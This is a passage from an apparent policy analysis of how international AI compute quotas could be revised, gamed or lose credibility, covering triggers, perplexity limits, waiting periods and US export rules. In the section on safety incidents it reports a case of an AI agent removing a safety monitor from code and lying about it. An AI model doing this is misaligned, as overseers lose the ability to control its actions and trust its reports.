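With notice, the early decision has no effect for three years and then corrects the hardware quota three months sooner than the scheduled decision would have, which saves about 5 percent of the total. By month 50, the information used to make the early decision is also three years old.

The last row assumes the cut in use fully offsets the jump. If the limit on capabilities R&D were 15 percent of a company's compute, as Larsen and Dean propose, the regulator would have to lower it to 3 percent. Companies would probably find ways to keep some of the gain. But even if the cut offset only a factor of 2.2, the total would be about 2.4, still far below 8.

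### What a trigger could measure

Nobody has used any of the following as a trigger for a compute quota, so the table gives judgments.

| Trigger | Speed | Measurability | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | days to weeks once a model is ready for testing | good for known abilities, poor for new ones | a developer has trained its model for the test |
| Measured training efficiency | months, because it takes several comparable models | requires compute records, and errors are large | a small model has copied a larger one |
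| Perplexity | during training | precise on one dataset, hard to compare between companies | the test data were unusually easy |
| Safety incidents | days | easy to count, hard to rank by severity | the cause was a configuration mistake |

Evaluation results are probably the easiest to explain to the public, but they only show abilities that someone thought to test for. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI expects its next models to have new capabilities but doesn't know which ones, and may not be testing for them.

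Training efficiency is closest to what a quota regulator needs because it directly measures how far the quota has drifted, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose a quota is exactly right, officials check it every quarter, and each measurement is typically off by a factor of two. A trigger set at a factor of 2.2 would fire by mistake in 26 percent of checks, with a 70 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If officials acted only after two readings in a row past the trigger on the same side, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 3 percent for any pair, but they would react three months later, which in the fivefold example is when the scheduled revision comes anyway.

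False alarms are harmful because, in the model, a quota that is five times too strict does as much harm as one that is five times too loose. With three months left, a full cut is worthwhile only if officials are at least 69 percent sure that the jump is real. If they make a smaller cut to reflect their doubt, they can act at 62 percent. At 70 percent confidence, for instance, they would cut the quota to about a third instead of a fifth.

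Safety incidents happen fast, but they provide little information about how much compute to allow. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its GPT-6 Astra agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. A regulator might reasonably restrict that model for a while, but couldn't derive a new hardware quota from the incident.

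Anthropic's proposed rules for US developers, published in June 2026, would have officials review the criteria for who is covered at least once a year and developers report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The company also wants to eventually replace compute thresholds with capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

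### Pachocki's limits based on perplexity

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, supports his case for common limits with OpenAI's own figures. The company tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which researchers also call the loss, on data the model hasn't trained on. Lower values mean better predictions. The post connects these values to what the models could do:

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test data | What OpenAI observed or expects |
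|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki proposes that developers commit to limits they won't cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Business Standard). One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other models read an AI's written reasoning to catch bad behavior. He wants the industry to agree on a first limit and the conditions for exceeding it, and then on a series of further limits.

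Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea, but The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it.

Perplexity is a fast trigger because developers can see the loss fall during a training run and stop before it reaches the limit. It also reflects gains from better algorithms and data. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

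Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers test on different data, and OpenAI's figures come from its internal code. An international regulator would need a shared test set that no developer had seen. Reasoning at length makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. By one estimate, the arrival of reasoning models improved capability as much as about ten times more pretraining compute would have, so a perplexity trigger would have missed a jump twice as large as the one in the example above.

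Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. As models approach it, each small drop in loss will correspond to a larger gain in ability. A trigger for revising the quota after every 0.05 drop would therefore fire too late as models get better.

Perplexity may be more useful as a measure of efficiency than as a limit. If companies also reported the compute behind each model, officials could calculate how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same perplexity. This measure would avoid the problem of models trained to do well on benchmarks, but it would still cover only pretraining.

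A limit tied to a milestone has no end date, which is reasonable if the danger depends on how well people can monitor AI. But a company financing a training cluster couldn't tell how long the limit would last, and could protect itself only by making sure the cluster could also earn back its cost by serving customers.

### Amodei's waiting period

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using new frontier models for this work, according to Common Dreams. The proposal also includes risk assessments before training, outside testing with government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

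*Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post from Freedom Bunker, adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new frontier models and exempts safety work.

The trigger is easy to observe, because a developer knows when it has finished a new model. The response is also limited. During the wait, the developer can still sell access to the new model and use its older models for research, so no hardware has to stand idle.

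If each generation of AI did most of the work on the next, the wait would allow at most four to six generations a year, however quickly the models worked. It would do little to limit a jump in training efficiency, because the restriction applies to the new model and the company could use the new training method for its next run the same day. At g = 3, efficiency would also improve by 20 to 31 percent during the wait if research continued at its usual pace without the new model.

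Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and said that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected that regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a particular model is, so judging models one at a time would fail. Both objections appear in Common Dreams. The second objection is also a problem for an agency deciding whether to extend the wait, since 90 days of testing helps only if the tests can detect whether a model is dangerous.

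Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said no incident prompted the delay and the company would extend it if progress was too slow. The delay resembles Pachocki's milestone, except that Anthropic alone decides when it has made enough progress.

### MIRI's emergency clause

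The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets the director-general change the training thresholds immediately, before governments have agreed. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

This avoids the usual choice between a fast decision and one that governments have accepted. The director-general can react to a new training method within a day, while the United States and China, the Council's first members, have a month to review the evidence. If both must agree, either one can end the emergency change by doing nothing.

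Thirty days is rather short for an emergency cut in the quota model. After a fivefold jump, a cut that lapses without an extension prevents a loss of 0.21, slightly less than the 0.25 burden of an ordinary revision. A decision by one official should be less burdensome than a negotiation between governments, so the cut could still be worthwhile. But most of its value comes from the chance that the Council will extend it.

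The clause works without long notice because the thresholds apply to training runs rather than to the number of chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, so a sudden change would interrupt few large projects. A sudden change would cost more under an agreement that allowed runs lasting months. A campus with $32 billion of computing equipment has to earn back about $0.9 billion every 30 days if its chips last three years, and it would lose much of that if it couldn't find other work for the chips.

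Emergency powers are safer for cuts than for increases. When a mistaken cut lapses, the developer can resume its training run. If the director-general raised the threshold by mistake, a developer could finish a more capable model in the 30 days before the old threshold returned, and the model would still exist afterward.

### The US rule on remote access to chips

The US license rule for overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies was an unscheduled change. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it on November 16, 2026, three days before it took effect. Suppliers also need a license to ship advanced chips to these data centers. The rule covers customers from other restricted countries too and applies above the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

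BIS gave existing data centers more time than new ones:

| Situation on November 19 | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Data center already serving these customers at scale | 90 days to obtain a license |
| Covered shipment already on its way | 30 days to arrive, in practice until December 21 |
| Chips ordered but not yet shipped | none |

Operators must receive the license within the 90 days, not just apply for it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The law firm adds that BIS hasn't defined how much computing power counts as the "significant volume" for which an existing data center needs a license. Companies can comment until January 19, but that doesn't delay the rule.

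The 30 days cover only shipments already aboard a carrier, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). In the construction example, the company orders its chips 15 months before installing them in racks. It would have had no protection for almost all of that time, even though it had already made its largest commitment.

The rule could take effect this quickly because much of it concerns how chips are used. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips a data center installed legally can need a new authorization if the owner starts renting them to a different customer. The rule also requires a license for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company.

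Earlier official advice gave operators little reason to expect this. BIS had told companies that selling computing capacity as a service wasn't subject to its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these arrangements, so companies may have violated it for three years without knowing. A 90-day transition offers those companies only limited protection.

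Contracts determine who pays for the change. An operator may have signed a multi-year contract to supply capacity to a Chinese customer, with no right to suspend the service. It may also be unable to identify its customers' customers, which now matters under the rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that operators add rights to audit, suspend and terminate, and that lenders expand the events that count as a default. The expanded default terms protect the lender but make the loan riskier for the operator.

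Dechert warns that lenders also have to consider late deliveries, lost customers and lower collateral values. Suppose a 100 MW data center has $3.2 billion of computing equipment that lasts three years, and a Chinese customer uses half of it. If the operator loses that customer and needs six months to find another, it falls about $270 million short of what it needs to earn back. The operator may be able to survive a change in use on a 90-day timetable because it keeps the chips and can rent them out again, whereas a hardware cut on the same timetable would leave it with nothing to rent.

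## How a revision schedule is gamed or loses credibility

A schedule with sensible dates can still fail, because states and companies change what they build and report once they know how officials will set the next quota. They may also stop believing the schedule.

### Building ahead of a revision

If each party's next quota depends on its installed capacity, every party has a reason to build before capacity is counted, even if nobody needs the chips. Suppose two states each run one million H100-equivalents, and the next revision will divide a total quota of two million between them in proportion to what each has installed on the day of the revision. Before then, either state can build another half million for $20 billion. Each values an extra million of quota at $120 billion, because it cares about security as well as revenue.

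| Who builds ahead | A's quota | B's quota | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | none | none |
| Only A | 1.2 million | 0.8 million | $4 billion | −$24 billion |
| Both | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | −$20 billion | −$20 billion |

State A does better by building, whether or not State B builds. If B holds back, A gains $4 billion by building. If B builds too, A loses $20 billion, but it would lose $24 billion by holding back. B is in the same position, so both build, and together they spend $40 billion on a million H100-equivalents that neither is allowed to run.

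Building ahead is worthwhile only if a state values a million units of quota at $100 billion or more, 2.5 times what the capacity costs. A company that sells inference may not value it that highly, but a government worried about a rival might.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which would have limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, set one limit as a share of each company's installed capacity. Approved cloud companies from the United States and 18 partner countries could have placed at most 7 percent of their total AI computing power in any one country outside that group. A company with two million H100-equivalents could therefore have installed 140,000 in such a country, plus another 70,000 for each further million it built at home.

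Most other buyers had to share one allocation per country, which gave them a different reason to hurry. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, RAND researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that if Amazon's cloud business came first, it would use part of the allocation. BIS required a purchase order with each license application, which would have discouraged speculative requests. But the order could be conditional on getting the license, so it committed the buyer to very little.

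A regulator can use chip orders to detect building ahead early. In the construction example, a company orders its chips 18 months before they go into operation, so the warning sign is a jump in orders 18 months before a count. Later, inspectors can compare a site's electricity use with the capacity of its chips to check whether the chips are idle, because idle chips use much less power.

The simplest remedy is to count capacity as of a date that has already passed. BIS published its rule on January 15, 2025, but counted from January 1. The rule may still have left a gap, because it counted licensed chips and companies didn't have to comply until May 15. Chips shipped before then might not have counted if exports to the destination country had not previously required a license.

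A past date also favors whoever had already built the most, and a state with few data centers may refuse to join on those terms. Allocating quotas by population or economic output would avoid both problems, but would give large quotas to some states that can't use them.

### Hiding what less compute can do

A party may also try to look less capable than it is. Martin Weitzman analyzed this problem in planned economies in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). A factory that beats its target gets a higher target the next year, so its manager has a reason to hold back. Likewise, a company that shows it can train its next model with a third of the compute gives the regulator a reason to cut its quota.

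In Weitzman's model, each revision closes a fixed share λ of the gap between the target and what the factory has achieved. If r is the interest rate over one revision interval, the factory keeps this share of the value of a lasting improvement:

r/(r + λ)

If revisions are annual, λ is 0.5 and the interest rate is 10 percent a year, a company keeps all of its gain until the first revision, half of it until the second, a quarter until the third, and so on. The present value of what it keeps is 17 percent of what the gain would be worth if the company kept all of it forever. The table shows the same calculation for other rules.

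| How the regulator revises the quota | Share of the gain the company keeps |
|---|---|
| every year, no notice | 17% |
| every year, 39 months' notice | 39% |
| every four years, no notice | 48% |
| every year, no notice, using the average of two parties | 58% |
| every year, no notice, using the average of ten parties | 92% |

Long notice and long intervals between revisions therefore give companies less reason to hide efficient methods, a benefit the quota model left out. Basing quotas on an average across companies works better still, since one company's discovery then has only a small effect on its own quota. Averaging works less well in an agreement between two states, which could also agree to hide their progress.

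*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies a planner who can't commit to future targets. An efficient firm may imitate an inefficient one in the first period to get an easier target in the second. To find out which firms are efficient, the planner has to offer better terms early on. A compute regulator could do this by promising not to use a company's efficiency report against it for a year or two.

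It would be hard to prove that companies were hiding efficiency gains, but there would probably be signs. Companies might stop publishing their training methods, or release their most efficient models just after each revision. Officials should also be suspicious if companies report much slower progress than outsiders estimate.

A regulator can't remove this incentive completely. A planner could leave a factory's target unchanged and accept some lost output, but a compute quota that isn't adjusted for better algorithms gets looser every year. The regulator therefore has to base revisions on some measure of algorithmic progress, and outside measurements are safer than the parties' own reports.

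### Promises that investors don't believe

Kydland and Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a government may break a promise that was sensible when made. In one of their examples, the government has a reason to withdraw a patent once the invention exists, because the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. But inventors who expect this will invent less.

A quota guarantee has the same weakness, which economists call time inconsistency. Before construction, the regulator wants companies to trust the guarantee. Once the companies have paid for the chips and installed them, a cut looks better to the regulator if algorithms have improved faster than expected. In the model, a typical quota set with an uncertain trend and 39 months' notice was wrong by a factor of about six, so officials would often be tempted to break the guarantee.

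Investors would charge for that risk. The $32 billion of computing equipment in the earlier example has to earn $10.7 billion a year to recover its cost if it lasts three years. The next table assumes that a broken promise closes the data center and leaves the chips worthless.

| Yearly chance that the regulator breaks its promise | Chance that the quota survives the 51 months to opening | Revenue needed per year after opening |
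|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | $10.7 billion |
| 10% | 64% | $12.4 billion |
| 20% | 39% | $14.6 billion |

The best warning sign that a schedule may lose credibility is a growing gap between the promised quota and the one officials would choose today. A regulator can keep that gap small by promising quotas for a shorter period or at a level it expects to be comfortable with. It can also write down in advance which events would justify an early cut, so that investors don't treat every cut as a broken promise.

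Compensation would make the regulator's promises more credible. In the worst case calculated earlier, a 30 percent cut cost the company $8.7 billion. If the regulator had to cover that loss, it would cut early only for a good reason. But an international regulator would need money to pay compensation, and its members would have to contribute before anyone knew who would receive it.

### What happened to the AI Diffusion Rule

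BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) notes that Congress requires BIS to write rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely" and can adapt to changing circumstances. BIS tried to do both in the AI Diffusion Rule by fixing allocations for three years and reviewing them annually after that.

For 2025 through 2027, most countries could each receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP, BIS's unit of computing capacity) of up to 790 million. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this as 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 for governments that signed an agreement with the United States. Once a country used up its allocation, BIS would deny further applications.

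A limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents would have been tight on its own, since that many draw only about 50 megawatts. But companies that passed security checks could get a separate allocation in each country, and these allocations rose every quarter until 2027. The table converts the allocations to H100-equivalents at 16,000 TPP per H100.

| Period | Limit per approved company in one country |
|---|---|
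| First quarter of 2025 | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| First quarter of 2026 | 119,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 267,000 |
| All of 2027 | 317,000 |

The allocations in the AI diffusion framework were scheduled to rise eightfold in two years. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the plan a "three-year roadmap" meant to make the rules predictable for industry. BIS set no allocations for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing.

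BIS's three-year roadmap was too short for a new site with a four-year grid wait. A company that decided to build in January 2025 would have opened the site in April 2029, more than a year after the last published allocation. The roadmap also got shorter as time passed, because BIS had not committed to adding a new year at each review.

The schedule lasted four months. The dates below come mainly from a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The March 2026 entry is from Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

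| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the rule, five days before a new president takes office |
| May 13, 2025 | the Commerce Department announces that it won't enforce the rule |
| May 15, 2025 | date from which companies would have had to comply |
| March 2026 | BIS withdraws a planned replacement from White House review |
| May 12, 2026 | GAO finds that the rule is still legally in effect |
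| November 19, 2026 | the formal repeal takes effect |

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed diplomatic relations. Companies had opposed the rule from the start, and Heim suggested at the time that some might be protesting so loudly because the next administration could drop it. Investors therefore had good reason to doubt the three-year allocations from the week BIS published them.

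During the 18 months between the announcement and the repeal, companies knew that BIS wouldn't enforce the old rule but didn't know what would replace it. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), BIS had planned to finish the repeal by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, in September, but it missed that date too. An advisory for data center operators on Mondaq (2026) described an industry unsure how to manage both current and possible future restrictions.

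A buyer in Malaysia, for example, faced three different policies in less than two years. In January 2025, BIS published an allocation for Malaysia through 2027. Four months later, the US government said it wouldn't enforce the rule. Since November 2026, the buyer has needed a license again, unless it belongs to a US company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the repeal also abolished the program that offered approved data center companies larger allocations. Any work a company had done to qualify therefore lost much of its value.

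The case shows that publishing several years of allocations doesn't make them believable if one government can abandon them with a press release. A year after companies had stopped preparing to comply, GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule the department should have submitted to Congress.

The repeal is weak evidence about how a compute quota would work in practice. The government removed the restriction before it applied, so nobody had to switch off chips. The rule "has never been enforced," according to the repeal text quoted by The Vanguard USA (2026). We therefore can't tell whether buyers would have built ahead or whether lenders would have trusted the numbers. One country also imposed the rule on others, and an agreement negotiated by several states might be harder to abandon, particularly if a state that left also freed its rivals from the limits.

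### Whether frequent negotiations weaken investment

In *Climate Contracts*, Harstad finds that short agreements discourage investment in clean energy, a kind of investment that weakens a country's position in the next round of talks. This finding doesn't carry over directly to data centers.

Data centers have the opposite effect. If a compute agreement runs out, the state with the most chips can train the most models, and other states have more reason to offer it a generous quota. Short agreements could therefore lead to too many data centers instead of too few. What matters is what happens if the negotiators fail to agree:

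| Investment before the talks | If the limits lapse without a deal | If the old schedule continues without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| clean energy, or moving chips from training to other work | weakens the state's position | strengthens it |
| more data centers for training | strengthens it | weakens it |

In the last column, a state with idle training chips needs the other states' consent to use them, so it has to offer something in return. Harstad's proposal to keep commitments in force until all signatories agree to change them would therefore also discourage building ahead, provided the scheduled quotas keep falling as algorithms improve. The proposal would work less well if states can leave easily, since idle chips make a threat to leave more serious.

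Private companies may still build too little under short agreements, because they can't count on their government to win them a larger quota. Suppose a company would make $10 billion on a campus if negotiators made room for it and lose $29 billion if they didn't. The $29 billion is the loss from the 30 percent worldwide cut in month 36, scaled up to the whole campus. The company should build only if it is at least 74 percent sure of getting the quota. A government that values the same campus at $40 billion for strategic reasons needs to be only 42 percent sure.

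The same agreement could thus discourage commercial data centers and encourage government-backed ones. Officials should watch for state subsidies or guarantees that rise shortly before negotiations, especially if private lending is falling at the same time.

Harstad's other remedy is to make a short agreement stricter, particularly near its end, so that countries still have a reason to invest in clean technology. If they can renegotiate, they can relax the limits after investing. A strict final year would also make building ahead more expensive, because the extra chips would sit idle for longer, but it would further discourage companies that are already reluctant to build.

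### Whether investors deserve protection at all

Some would argue that investors who build under a known risk of cuts deserve no protection. Data center companies know that governments are discussing limits on AI, and they can charge higher prices or build less in response. If officials always spare finished projects, companies keep the profits while the public bears the risk.

Kydland and Prescott's second example supports this objection. A government says it won't protect houses on a flood plain, but people build there anyway because they expect the government to build dams once the houses exist. If a quota were always raised to fit finished data centers, companies would have the same reason to build more than it allows.

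One reply is that investment costs more without a guarantee. In the earlier example, a 10 percent yearly risk of closure meant the chips had to earn 17 percent more revenue, and customers would pay at least part of that. This is a good argument against risks that the regulator creates unnecessarily, such as political swings or 18 months without a clear rule. It is much weaker when a quota is cut because better algorithms have made the same chips more dangerous. That risk exists with or without a guarantee, and the higher price correctly discourages some construction.

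A second reply is that cuts without notice could discourage states from participating. A state with 10 gigawatts of campuses at the most expensive stage of construction could lose about $87 billion from a 30 percent worldwide cut without notice. It might refuse to join an agreement that allowed this, or leave when the cut came. Even someone who thinks investors deserve nothing may have to offer them notice, because the quota would limit very little without the states that own the most chips.

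Sudden quota cuts and long protection from cuts both create safety risks. Owners facing a sudden loss have more reason to hide chips or lobby against the cut, and a regulator who knows how much a cut would destroy may hesitate to make it. Long protection leaves dangerous capacity running, and a company that knows its training quota will fall in three years can use those years to train as much as possible. If the danger is serious and close, long protection is the worse problem, and investors should bear the loss.

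The objection also depends on what the government told investors. In January 2025, BIS gave approved companies quota figures for 2027 and said it had none for 2028. A company that planned to open a data center in 2028 knowingly accepted that risk, but one that ordered chips for 2027 because of the published figures had a better claim to notice of any change, though not to a guaranteed profit.
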